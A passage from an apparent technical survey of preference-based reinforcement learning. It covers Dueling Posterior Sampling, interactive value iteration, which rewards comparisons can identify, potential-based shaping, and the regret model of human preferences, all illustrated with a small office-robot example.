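The rate guarantees little about short runs. With rewards in suitable units, the linear preference model allows returns to differ by at most ½, so in 50-step episodes even the worst policy loses at most 0.01 per step, or 0.01T over T steps. For the river, with six states and two actions, the rate is about 10√T, which exceeds 0.01T until about a million steps, or 10,000 comparisons. Before then, even a learner that always chose the worst policy would stay within the rate.

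*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a 2026 survey, describes another limit, which applies to posterior sampling in general. A Bayesian regret bound is an average over the problems that are likely under the prior, so the algorithm can learn much more slowly on individual hard problems.

The theorem also requires a finite number of states and actions, a fixed episode length, bounded rewards and a person who judges by summed reward. Its most restrictive assumption is that preference probabilities rise linearly with the difference in returns. The probability that a random episode from one policy beats a random episode from another is then exactly ½ plus the difference in their expected returns. The policy more likely to be preferred is therefore the one with the higher expected return, which is the quantity value iteration maximises.

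Under some preference models, comparisons may not favor the policy with the higher expected return. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, give an example with a noiseless judge. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the expected return but loses 90% of comparisons. They also prove that, with such a judge, preferences between policies can form a cycle, so that no policy beats all the others.

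A learned reward table helps here because value iteration can weigh a rare reward of 1 against a certain reward of 0.01. But the result depends on the sizes of the rewards, and if a noiseless judge compares only these outcomes, we can learn only their order.

In one step of their proof, Novoseller and colleagues argue that the sampled rewards converge to the true ones, which cannot be right for fixed-length episodes. Every trajectory has h steps, so the entries of each difference row sum to zero, and adding the same constant to every reward changes no comparison. No amount of data therefore shrinks the posterior variance in the direction of this shift. The shift adds the same amount to every trajectory's return, so it cannot change the optimal policy. A repaired proof may well preserve the result about behaviour, but it cannot show that the reward table converges to the true one.

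### What the simulations found

The experiments covered the river, the random problems (ten states and five actions each) and the car, with simulated preferences and 100 runs per algorithm.

Novoseller and colleagues included two other learners for comparison. Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), an earlier preference-based algorithm that Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat, explores by taking random actions with a fixed probability. Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning (PSRL) uses the same draw-and-plan routine as Dueling Posterior Sampling but receives the true reward at every step, so its performance is roughly the best a preference-based version could achieve.

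Dueling Posterior Sampling receives only one binary preference for every two episodes, yet it was competitive even with PSRL, which receives a numerical reward at every step. The theory does not cover the car results, because those episodes end early when the car reaches the hilltop.

More accurate answers from a person don't guarantee faster learning. The river environment has a small reward that is easy to find and a large one that takes persistent swimming to reach. Most versions of the algorithm did better there with moderately noisy preferences (c = 1) than with nearly noiseless ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that accurate answers make it harder to escape the small reward. This may be because the early comparisons consistently favour the easy reward, so the posterior narrows around it and draws that send the swimmer upstream become rare.

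The comparison was fair to EPMC, since they tuned its two settings separately for each environment and noise level, trying 81 combinations with 100 runs of each. They tuned their own algorithm only on nearly noiseless preferences. They judged the settings for both algorithms by the reward collected, so the tuning did not favour an accurate table over an inaccurate one that led to the same behaviour.

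### Asking questions during planning

Dueling Posterior Sampling uses value iteration to compute a policy from rewards, without asking questions during the calculation. The method in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) does ask questions during value iteration. Its planner is given the dynamics and the order of the possible rewards, from worst to best, but not their sizes. It queries a tutor only when it can't determine which of two actions is better.

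The method replaces each value with a list of counts. If the rewards come in k levels, r₁ < r₂ < … < rₖ, the value of a state records how many rewards of each level the agent expects to collect from there. The planner sets the lowest level to 0 and the highest to 1, which loses nothing. To choose between two actions, it goes through up to three checks:

- It looks for a winner by order alone. If one list has at least as many rewards at or above every level as the other, it is at least as good whatever the sizes are.
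- Otherwise it considers every set of sizes that agrees with the answers so far. These sets form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and a linear program finds whether one list wins throughout it.
- If neither list does, it asks the tutor which is better. The answer adds a flat boundary that cuts the polytope down.

The robot example shows how little this may require. Its rewards have three levels: moving is worst, waiting is in the middle and a step at Desk is best. If the worst reward is set to 0 and the best to 1, the only unknown is the reward for waiting, x, whose true value is ¼. The planner works backwards from the last step, where the order of the rewards is enough to show that waiting is better than moving.

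In Corridor with two steps left, the planner must ask the tutor to choose between two waits (2x) and a move followed by a step at Desk (1). The tutor prefers the move, so x is at most ½. At Dock with three steps left, the choice is between three waits (3x) and two moves followed by a step at Desk (1). The tutor again prefers moving, so x is at most ⅓. The ordering of the rewards determines every other choice, so the planner has the optimal policy after two questions.

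The regression also used two comparisons, but it produced positive rewards for moving. Interactive Value Iteration does better mainly because it starts with much more information. Its input specifies that both moves share a level, that both kinds of waiting share another, and how the levels rank. Its questions are also well chosen, since each one settles a decision needed for planning.

It is just as selective about when to stop. At the end, x could be anything up to ⅓, so a step at Desk exceeds a wait by at least twice as much as a wait exceeds a move. The true ratio is 3, but 2 or 200 would fit the answers equally well. The policy is exactly right even though the rewards are only known to lie within a range. Finding out how much somebody dislikes the robot's wear and tear would take more questions, which planning doesn't need.

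Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, but answering them can still be tiring in practice. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* tests the method on randomly generated problems with five actions and ten reward levels. The method needed about 80 questions for 100 states and 120 for 300 states. Three changes reduced the 300-state figure to about 40. The revised planner waits until it has computed all the options before asking, because a third option may beat both of the ones it can't rank. It also picks the question that splits the remaining polytope most evenly, and it tolerates small mistakes in the early sweeps.

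The same changes cut the count from 170 to 71 in a problem about guiding a person with dementia through a task such as handwashing, and from 189 to 66 in one about allocating computer servers. The number of reward levels affected the count much more than the number of states did. A table whose entries could all have different sizes would therefore be a hard case.

In all these tests, the answers came from randomly generated rewards. The method treats every answer as correct, so one wrong answer can permanently remove the true rewards from the polytope. If the tutor had answered the robot's first question wrongly, the method would have restricted x to at least ½, and the planner would have left the robot in Corridor with two steps to go.

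The questions can also be strange. When outcomes are random and later rewards count for less, the lists contain fractions, and a tutor may have to compare 0.8 of one reward plus 2.7 of another with a similar mixture. These fractions are expected counts, which a person cannot watch the way they can watch two trajectories.

Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy use an approximate form of value iteration on lists of this kind to find the candidates that could be best under some rewards, without consulting the user at that stage. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* reports a trial in which waiting three sweeps before asking lowered the number of questions to about 25 on a 50-state problem, but warns that the number of lists per state can easily grow very large when questions are postponed.

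### When the dynamics change

Another reason to learn rewards is that they can be reused when the environment changes. Dueling Posterior Sampling keeps its beliefs about rewards and dynamics in separate models. If the building changes, one can discard the dynamics, keep the rewards, observe the new building and run value iteration again, without asking the person any more questions. A policy can't be reused this way because it combines what the person wants with how the old building worked.

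Suppose the doors in the robot's office now stick, so each attempt to move succeeds only half the time but always incurs the same penalty. The robot still starts at Dock with four steps.

| How the robot chooses its actions | Expected true return |
|---|---|
| Never leaves Dock | 0 |
| Follows the policy that was optimal before the change | −0.25 |
| Replans with the true rewards | +0.125 |
| Replans with the two-comparison table | −1 |

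Replanning with the true rewards works best, as the argument predicts. The new plan tries to leave Dock once and stops if the door sticks, whereas the old policy tries again when Desk is no longer worth the effort.

The learned table does worst. In the old office, its positive rewards for moving were harmless because the robot never reached the situations where they mattered. With sticking doors, the robot reaches them half the time and keeps pushing at the door until the episode ends. Keeping the old policy would have been better than replanning from these rewards.

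So the argument holds for accurate rewards, but good behaviour in the original environment is not evidence that the rewards are accurate. The variances would have given some indication that they were inaccurate. The learned numbers must also be rewards rather than advantages, because advantages depend on the old dynamics. Finally, the person's judgement must depend only on the listed states and actions. If someone finds a robot rattling at a stuck door more annoying than one rolling through an open door, the old table cannot express that preference.

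Novoseller and colleagues kept the dynamics fixed within each experiment, so they provide the separate models that reuse requires but no test of it.

### Finite-time guarantees

Xu and colleagues criticised Dueling Posterior Sampling for having only an asymptotic guarantee, and argued that the time its estimates take to settle could grow exponentially with episode length. They also said that value iteration is "generally not applicable" to preference-based learning, because the rewards are hidden and adding the same constant to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. That claim is too strong for fixed-length episodes, where the added constant doesn't affect the plan, but it is fair for methods that need unbiased estimates of long-term values, which comparisons cannot provide.

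Their own method also sweeps backward, but it uses a person's comparisons instead of numbers. It starts at the last step. In each state, it tries pairs of actions, following the best policy found so far for the rest of the episode, and a person compares the results until one action wins. Then it moves one step earlier.

When the learner can't be placed directly in a given state, it first has to travel there. Xu and colleagues train it to do this with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and an artificial reward of 1 for arriving. With a standard method for choosing the pairs, getting within ε of the optimal return takes on the order of H²SA log(S/δ)/ε² comparisons, where H is the episode length and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

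In simulations on a 4 × 4 grid and on random problems with 20 states, this method found better policies than Dueling Posterior Sampling for the same number of episodes. The comparison favoured this method because only the final policy was scored, while Dueling Posterior Sampling aims to perform well throughout. Still, the result weakens the case for learning rewards as a route to good behaviour, since this method finds a best action for each state and time without producing a readable reward table.

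*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) later returned to value iteration. It converts preference feedback into rewards that a standard algorithm can use. For problems small enough to store in a table, it pairs this conversion with a version of value iteration that adds a bonus to uncertain state-action pairs to encourage exploration. The combination needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of comparisons grows with S²A² instead of SA, and it is higher when the person's answers depend only weakly on differences in reward.

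*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct successor to Dueling Posterior Sampling. Its algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), also draws two sets of dynamics and rewards, plans with each and has a rater compare the resulting trajectories. PSPL replaces the linear preference model with the Bradley–Terry model and allows for a rater who knows the true rewards only imperfectly. It can also start from earlier comparisons.

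Their guarantee bounds the final policy's shortfall after K episodes to the order of √(S²AH³/K), for a fixed set of earlier comparisons. For a problem the size of the river, this is 3,000/√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. Returns there cannot exceed 50 on their scale, so the bound is uninformative until about 3,600 episodes have passed.

The posterior has no simple formula under the Bradley–Terry model, so the practical version of PSPL approximates random draws from it. It keeps each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, adds noise to the prior, and finds the most probable rewards and dynamics given the comparisons it kept. Repeating this with different random choices gives different tables of rewards and dynamics, and value iteration or a similar method can plan with each.

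Agnihotri and colleagues report that PSPL had lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling on the river and car problems, over five runs. Both algorithms started with the same 1,000 earlier comparisons, but PSPL was also given the rater's reliability. The preferences were again simulated.

Real comparisons often come from several people who disagree. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes a limit on the sources' total departure from a common standard. It gives upper and lower bounds on regret that grow in the same way with the number of episodes, the number of sources and the size of the departures. The paper also allows rewards that apply to a whole trajectory and don't split into steps. That makes the guarantee more general, but there may then be no state-action table to plan with or read.

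### Problems too large to sweep

Exact value iteration quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. The car has 100 states and three actions, so there are 30,000 transition probabilities to learn. A machine with six measurements, each divided into ten bands, would have a million states and, with three actions, three trillion transition probabilities. Xu and colleagues warn that Dueling Posterior Sampling can be so slow that it is usable only on problems with a few states.

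The most direct substitute is approximate value iteration. It does the one-step look-ahead for a sample of states and fits a function, such as a neural network, to predict the results for the rest. The earlier error bound extends to this case: if the fitted function is never off by more than u in any sweep, the error has the same effect as changing the rewards by up to u, so it adds at most 2hu to the loss. This condition is hard to guarantee, because a fitted function is usually accurate near its training data but may be far off elsewhere, and maximising over actions tends to select overestimates.

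*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) uses kernels, which share information between similar states and actions, and proves a high-probability limit on regret without requiring the states and actions to fit in a small table. The planner adds random noise to its estimates, which makes them optimistic in roughly one episode in six, often enough for the limit to hold.

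*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) departs further from the original method. It samples long-term action values without modeling the dynamics, and its regret also grows with the square root of time. A reader would see these values instead of the rewards in Dueling Posterior Sampling, and the values mix what the person wants with what the environment makes possible.

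Most large applications replace value iteration's sweep over states with policy optimisation, as Christiano and colleagues did. This method runs the current policy, scores the results with the learned reward and adjusts the policy towards behaviour that scored well. It may settle on a policy far from optimal for that reward.

Exact value iteration makes the rewards easier to interpret, because a bad plan must come from the rewards or the dynamics, and a reader can check both and redo the arithmetic. A bad plan from a policy-optimisation method may instead come from a failed search, even if the reward is fine. A weak search can also hide an error in the reward that a stronger search would have exploited.

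## Which rewards the comparisons can and cannot determine

More comparisons usually improve a reward table, but some errors remain no matter how many comparisons the person answers. A reward, or a difference between two rewards, is identifiable if unlimited comparisons of the kind collected would determine it. A table can fit every answer and still be wrong about anything that isn't identifiable.

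Whether such an error matters depends on how someone will use the table. Two different tables for the office robot can be related in several ways:

- They can fit the same comparisons, like the true table and a copy with 1 added to all five rewards.
- They can have the same optimal policies but fit different comparisons. Raising the reward for a step at Desk from 3 to 5 leaves the best action unchanged in every place and at every step, but it raises the probability of preferring B to C from 0.95 to 0.99.
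- They can differ in both respects, like the true table and the one that gives +1 for every move and nothing for being at Desk.

The added 1 also leaves the robot's optimal policies unchanged. Ambiguity is dangerous when two tables fit the same comparisons but have different optimal policies, because no amount of data can then determine which policy is right.

Under the Bradley–Terry model with a known temperature, unlimited answers to one question determine the exact difference between the two trajectories' returns. This difference is r · x, where r is the vector of rewards and x is the row of differences in visit counts. A weighted sum of rewards is therefore identifiable exactly when its weights are a linear combination of these difference rows. The robot's eleven trajectories give only four linearly independent rows, while the reward table has five entries. These four rows determine the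 difference between any two entries, but not a constant added to all five.

### A constant added to every reward

This constant is harmless only while all episodes have the same length. When episodes can end early, it can ruin the plan.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches Desk, where the task ends. The table now has four entries, for waiting and moving at Dock and in Corridor, and all four are −1. The robot should go straight to Desk, for a return of −2. If we add 2 to every entry, each step gives a reward of 1 instead. Reaching Desk would end these rewards, so the best policy is to never go there.

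Comparisons between segments of equal length can't distinguish these two tables. Any segment of k steps has a partial return of −k under the first table and k under the second, so both tables predict a tie. Comparing a two-step trip with a four-step trip can distinguish them. With c = 1, the person prefers the shorter trip with probability 0.88 under the first table and 0.12 under the second.

The car problem has the same structure. Two runs that time out have equal returns, so a person who judges by summed reward would choose between them at random. A comparison gives evidence about the constant only if at least one of its runs reaches the hilltop before timing out.

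### Potential-based shaping

Shaping adds rewards so that an agent is rewarded sooner for good actions, and it is easy to get wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

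Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. One gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a transition from s to s′, the added reward is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, or 1 if there is no discounting. Without discounting, the rider loses on the way out exactly what it gains on the way back, so a loop adds nothing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use the same idea as an informal rule, that shaping should not reward cycles.

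This follows from subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the value-iteration equation. The result is the same equation for the shaped rewards, with every long-term value in state s lower by Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state change by the same amount, so the actions' ranking stays the same. If the task ends and there is no discounting, the final state must have a potential of zero. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

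This is useful to a designer, but it causes trouble for anyone trying to infer rewards. Without discounting, the added rewards along a segment cancel except at the two ends, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). Comparisons between segments that share a start and an end therefore can't detect shaping at all. For the errand, every completed trip starts at Dock and ends at Desk, so these three tables fit all comparisons of completed trips equally well:

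| Potentials (Desk is 0) | Wait at Dock | Move from Dock | Wait in Corridor | Move from Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dock 0, Corridor 5 | −1 | +4 | −1 | −6 |
| Dock −2, Corridor −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Under all three tables, the robot goes straight to Desk, and each unnecessary wait lowers the return by 1. But a reader of the second table would conclude that the owner is very pleased when the robot leaves Dock and displeased when it arrives at Desk. The third table uses the optimal long-term values as potentials, so its entries are optimal advantages, which show how much return each action loses compared with the best action. We therefore cannot tell from completed trips whether a table contains rewards or advantages.

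The second table is safe only if every episode runs to completion. With a four-step limit, the best plan under that table is to move to Corridor and wait there, which returns 4 − 3 = 1, while going to Desk still returns −2. Comparing a completed trip with one that stopped in Corridor would have exposed the problem.

A constant shift in reward can be a form of shaping. With a discount factor γ, giving every state the same potential k adds the constant (γ − 1)k to every reward. In a task that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, so this shift no longer counts as harmless shaping.

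### State-action pairs that always occur together

The choice of comparisons can create further ambiguity. In the four-step office, suppose the person compares only B, C and D. Each includes two moves, so the rewards for moving cancel in every comparison, as they did for B and C. We can infer from the answers that the two kinds of waiting are equally good and that a step at Desk is better than either by 3, but we cannot infer the penalty for moving.

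A reward of −10 for leaving Dock therefore fits the comparisons as well as the true reward of −1. Trajectory B returns 4 if the reward is −1, so the robot should leave at once, but it returns −5 if the reward is −10, so the robot should never leave. Value iteration finds the optimal policy for each reward table, so it gives opposite policies for the two.

This is an instance of the shaping problem. Giving Corridor and Desk a potential of −9 and Dock a potential of 0 turns the −1 into −10. B, C and D all end at Desk, so comparing them doesn't reveal the change, but the planner can also choose trajectory A, which ends at Dock. Asking the person to compare C with A would settle which policy is right, because the probability of preferring C is 0.73 under the true table and about 0.0003 under the other. However, this comparison would determine only the total reward for the two moves. Finding the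 reward for each move requires a trajectory with a single move.

If some features of a state always occur together, the learner may reward the wrong one, an error known as causal confusion.

### The limits with unlimited data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much would remain unknown about the reward function if the person could compare everything, and did the same for other kinds of data. They group reward functions that would produce the same data, then separately group those that would give the same result in some application, such as computing an optimal policy. The data is sufficient for the application if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result.

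Their setting has discounted rewards and no fixed horizon, and a reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state. The table below gives the main results for comparisons. In every row, the rewards of transitions that can't occur also stay unknown. In the rows for whole trajectories, the rewards of transitions the agent can't reach stay unknown too.

| What the person compares | How they answer | What stays undetermined |
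|---|---|---|
| Any segments, of any length | Bradley–Terry | Nothing else |
| Whole trajectories | Bradley–Terry | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states |
| Any segments, of any length | Without noise | At least the scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
| Whole trajectories | Without noise | At least shaping and the scale; the full extent is unknown |
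| Lotteries over whole trajectories | Without noise | Shaping and the scale |

The result in the first row relies on an odd comparison, which Skalse and colleagues allow, between a single step and an empty segment with a return of zero. If the person prefers the step with probability P, its reward is c · ln(P / (1 − P)). For a step at Desk, P is 0.95 and the formula gives about 3. In practice, it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether one step at Desk is better than nothing happening at all. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on segment length to future work, but if all segments must have the same length, a constant can again be added to every reward without changing any probability. The formula also requires a known temperature c, because doubling c and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

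Noisy answers are more informative than perfect ones here, because the error rate shows how much two trajectories differ in reward. A noiseless judge puts the robot's eleven trajectories in the same order for any Desk reward above 2, so its answers cannot distinguish 2.5 from 3. In the original office this makes no difference to the plan. But if the doors stick half the time, the best plan from Dock is to try the door once when a step at Desk is worth 3, and to stay put when it is worth 2.5. As Skalse and colleagues point out, knowing only the order of outcomes is not enough when the environment is random. This advantage of noise depends on the errors following the Bradley–Terry formula, and many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the differences.

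Knowing the optimal policies determines far less about the reward than any of the Bradley–Terry comparisons do. One can choose a new long-term value for every state, set the rewards of the optimal actions to match, and give every other action any lower reward, without changing which actions are optimal. This is why Bradley–Terry comparisons are enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment, even when they leave shaping undetermined.

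Shaping can do harm when the environment changes. If only the door at Dock sticks in the errand example, and it fails half the time, the robot needs one extra step on average, so its expected return under the true rewards falls from −2 to −3. Under the table with +4 for leaving Dock and −6 for leaving Corridor, the expected return rises from −2 to +2, because each failed push also earns 4. A robot using this table would choose the faulty door over a working one.

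The problem is worse for rewards that depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that with some kinds of data, such as demonstrations, the learned reward can take any value wherever the dynamics have changed. This does not apply to state-action tables, but they note that in a deterministic environment such a table can still hide any potential-based shaping. Data from several environments can remove some ambiguity. For example, if the person watches the robot at the sticking door and prefers trips with fewer failed pushes, those preferences rule out the +4 table.

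### Looking for every compatible reward

Novoseller and colleagues aimed to infer rewards only "to the extent necessary for good decision-making", so errors are acceptable in states that a good policy never visits. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) instead aim to recover the full set of rewards that would reproduce the person's preferences between every pair of trajectories. They argue that a reward accurate over all states and actions is safer, easier to interpret and easier to transfer to a new environment, though they accept that finding it usually takes more questions.

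Their reward table can vary by time step, so with S states, A actions and H steps it has SAH entries. They also assume the learner can show the person any sequence of state-action pairs. The learner can then ask the person to compare two trajectories that differ in a single pair, which isolates the difference between two rewards.

Drago and colleagues prove two lower bounds on the number of questions a learner must ask a noiseless judge in the worst case. A learner that chooses all its questions in advance needs at least HSA(SA − 1)/2, enough to compare every two state-action pairs at every time step. For the river, with 12 pairs and 50 steps, that is 3,300. A learner that chooses each question after seeing the previous answers can use a sorting method, because if X beats Y and Y beats Z, it doesn't have to ask about X and Z. It needs at least on the order of HSA log₂(SA) questions, or roughly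 2,150 for the river, ignoring constant factors.

Even a complete ranking at every step may not be enough to predict preferences between whole trajectories, because those also depend on how large the gaps in reward are. If a step at Desk were worth 1.5 instead of 3, moving would still rank below waiting and waiting below Desk, but C's return would be −0.5 and the person would prefer A.

Stopping early can also cause large errors. Drago and colleagues prove that leaving out one necessary question can, in the worst case, produce an error as large as the whole range of possible rewards. Without that answer, either of two trajectories could rank higher, and noiseless answers don't limit how far apart their rewards are. This is a worst-case result, so some partial tables may still be useful.

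Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exact probability of one answer determines the exact difference between two rewards. The learner then needs only H(SA − 1) different questions, or 550 for the river, to determine the rewards up to an additive constant at each time step. Drago and colleagues call a smallest sufficient set of questions a query basis. If we draw each state-action pair as a point and each question as a line between two points, a basis for one time step connects all the points without loops.

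Some bases are much better than others because the learner has to estimate each probability from repeated answers, and the same error matters more when the probability is close to 0 or 1. With c = 1, mistaking 0.5 for 0.505 changes the estimated reward difference by 0.02, while mistaking 0.99 for 0.995 changes it by 0.70. Drago and colleagues measure this with the index of a basis, which is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its questions, where p is the probability that the person prefers the first trajectory. The index reaches its maximum of ¼ when p = 0.5 for every question. Their bound on the number of answers grows with one over the square of the index.

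The best basis therefore ranks the entries by reward and compares each with its neighbour. For the robot's five rewards, the largest gap between neighbours is 3, between waiting and a step at Desk, which gives an index of 0.045. A chain that compares Desk directly with a move has a gap of 4 and an index of 0.018, so the bound requires about 6.5 times as many answers. Drago and colleagues find it counterintuitive that comparisons between entries with the most similar rewards are the most useful, and suggest that this may be a weakness of the Bradley–Terry model.

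Since the learner doesn't know the ranking at the start, the algorithm first looks for a good basis. It repeats all the candidate questions, drops those that are very unlikely to belong to a near-optimal basis, and then estimates the rewards from the basis it finds. In simulations with random problems, value iteration on the recovered rewards gave policies very close to optimal. However, with three states, three actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the search took an average of 342 rounds even at the loosest setting, and each round can include up to 36 questions per time step. With rewards up to 5 and the strictest setting, the average was 191,250 rounds, which is more questions than any person would answer.

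Real environments also restrict which trajectories one can show, a more basic difficulty that Drago and colleagues acknowledge. In the robot's office, changing any action before the last one also changes where the robot is at the next step, so only the final action can be swapped on its own. Potential-based shaping then becomes possible again if rewards can vary by time step. For example, adding 5 to the reward for leaving Dock at the first step and subtracting 5 from the reward for every action in Corridor at the second step leaves every four-step return unchanged. The result that only one constant per step stays undetermined depends on showing people trajectories that the robot could never produce.

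### Which entries a reader can trust

With episodes of fixed length, the sign of a single entry means nothing. If we add 1 to the robot's true rewards, waiting gets +1, moving gets 0 and a step at Desk gets +4. Only the differences are meaningful. Waiting is 1 better than moving, and a step at Desk is 3 better than waiting, so the +1 doesn't show that the owner likes the robot to wait at Dock. When episodes can end early, signs matter a lot, and a reader should check that the comparisons included episodes of different lengths.

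If shaping is also possible, even the difference in reward between two actions in the same state can mislead. In the errand tables, moving from Dock has the same reward as waiting in one table and 5 more in another. Shaping doesn't change the optimal advantages or the differences in return between trajectories with the same start and end. A reader can compute the advantages by value iteration, but they depend on the dynamics, so they no longer describe what the person wants in itself.

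Normalisation makes tables easier to compare. For example, one can set the reward for waiting at Dock to zero and express the other rewards relative to it. This adds no information, and a reader who doesn't know the convention may mistake the zero for a finding. Ridge regression also imposes conventions. With fixed-length episodes, its estimates always sum to zero, and if the person compares only B, C and D, it assigns exactly 0 to both moves. The learner has no evidence about the moves in that case, although the zero looks like indifference.

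The posterior variances show the difference, since both moves keep their full initial variance of 1. The free constant is harder to see in them. The sum of the robot's five rewards keeps its initial variance of 5 however many four-step trajectories the person compares, so the variance of a single entry can never fall below 0.2, while the variance of a difference between two entries can shrink to zero. A table with only one error bar per entry overstates the learner's uncertainty about the differences, which matter more than the single entries, so it should also report the variances of the differences.

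Planning with several draws from the posterior, as Dueling Posterior Sampling does, also shows whether the remaining ambiguity affects behaviour. If the person has compared only B, C and D, some draws will keep the robot at Dock, so it is worth asking the person about the penalty for moving. If every draw gives the same plan, the ambiguity matters only to people who want to read the rewards or reuse them elsewhere. These checks all depend on people comparing summed rewards. If people instead judge how far each action falls short of the best one, the same answers determine different things about the rewards.

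## What the numbers mean if people judge decisions rather than outcomes

Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another, two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so someone who judged by summed reward would choose between them at random, but most people would surely pick the first.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use a pair like this to argue that people judge how good an agent's decisions were. If that is right, the usual methods still fit numbers to people's choices, but those numbers are not rewards.

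### The regret preference model

Knox and colleagues measure the quality of decisions by regret, the expected return that a segment's actions give up against the best available actions:

regret(σ) = Σₜ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. Each bracket is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, so regret is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. The preference model then has the same logistic form as before:

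P(X ≻ Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(Y) − regret(X))))

In the example, each step away from the goal loses two points, one for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. The two clips therefore have regrets of 0 and 4, and the model predicts that people will choose the first with probability 0.98.

When nothing in the environment is random, the values in the middle of the segment cancel:

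regret(σ) = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

The formula still includes summed reward, but it also includes the prospects at the start and end of the clip. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but has not yet hit it, so it has lost no reward. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher partial return, although the car is about to be wrecked.

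When outcomes are random, regret does not depend on luck. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it was still a bad decision, and the regret model counts it as one.

The two models agree on the office robot's four complete trajectories. A, B, C and D have regrets of 4, 0, 3 and 3. Each regret is 4 minus the trajectory's return, so the difference between any two trajectories is the same under both models. This holds whenever the environment is deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. The models can disagree on segments. If a person compares one step of waiting at Dock with one step of moving, with four steps left, the summed-reward model predicts that they will choose waiting with probability 0.73, while the regret model predicts that they will choose moving with probability 0.95.

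### Testing the models on people

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play a delivery game. A van drives around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. Each step costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin earns $1 and a roadblock costs $1. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. After removing people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

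Each model's score is its average log loss on held-out answers, where lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, the summed-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The regret model predicts the answers better than the summed-reward model, but neither fits closely. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of about 57%, against 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because participants could also answer "same" and neither model predicts ties.

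A second, more direct test compared pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3), which summed reward alone cannot explain.

The study covers one task, and its participants knew the rewards and the dynamics, which made it easier for them to judge decisions well. But the researchers deliberately made the best route hard to work out, which disadvantages a model that assumes people recognise good decisions. They also collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the summed-reward model, which without it had learned a policy worse than moving at random.

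Both models produced near-optimal policies when they learned rewards from about 180 or more human preferences and planned with value iteration. With between 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often than the other model. People's departures from judging by summed reward therefore did little harm to the learned policies once there were enough answers.

### Identifying the policy but not the reward

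Knox and colleagues also prove that regret-based preferences always contain enough information for a learner to act well. Suppose the learner has infinitely many preferences for every pair of segments of some fixed length. It can then rank all these segments by regret. The top segments have zero regret, so they contain only optimal actions, and every optimal action appears in at least one of them. The ranking therefore identifies the optimal actions in every state, and any reward function that reproduces the preferences must have the same optimal policies.

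Preferences based on summed reward carry no such guarantee, since noiseless answers show only the order of outcomes. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a prize or −10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet someone who judges by summed reward, without noise, gives the same answers in both cases. Someone who judges by regret would prefer both risky outcomes to the safe one if the prize is 11, and the safe one to both if it is 9, so a single comparison between the safe outcome and a risky one shows whether the gamble is worth taking.

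The theorem only guarantees the right optimal policies, though, which is a low standard for someone who wants to read the rewards. Regret depends on the rewards only through the optimal advantages, which potential-based shaping leaves unchanged, so regret-based preferences can't reveal shaping, whichever segments people compare. If Knox and colleagues are right about people, the comparisons carry more information about what to do but less about what is rewarding.

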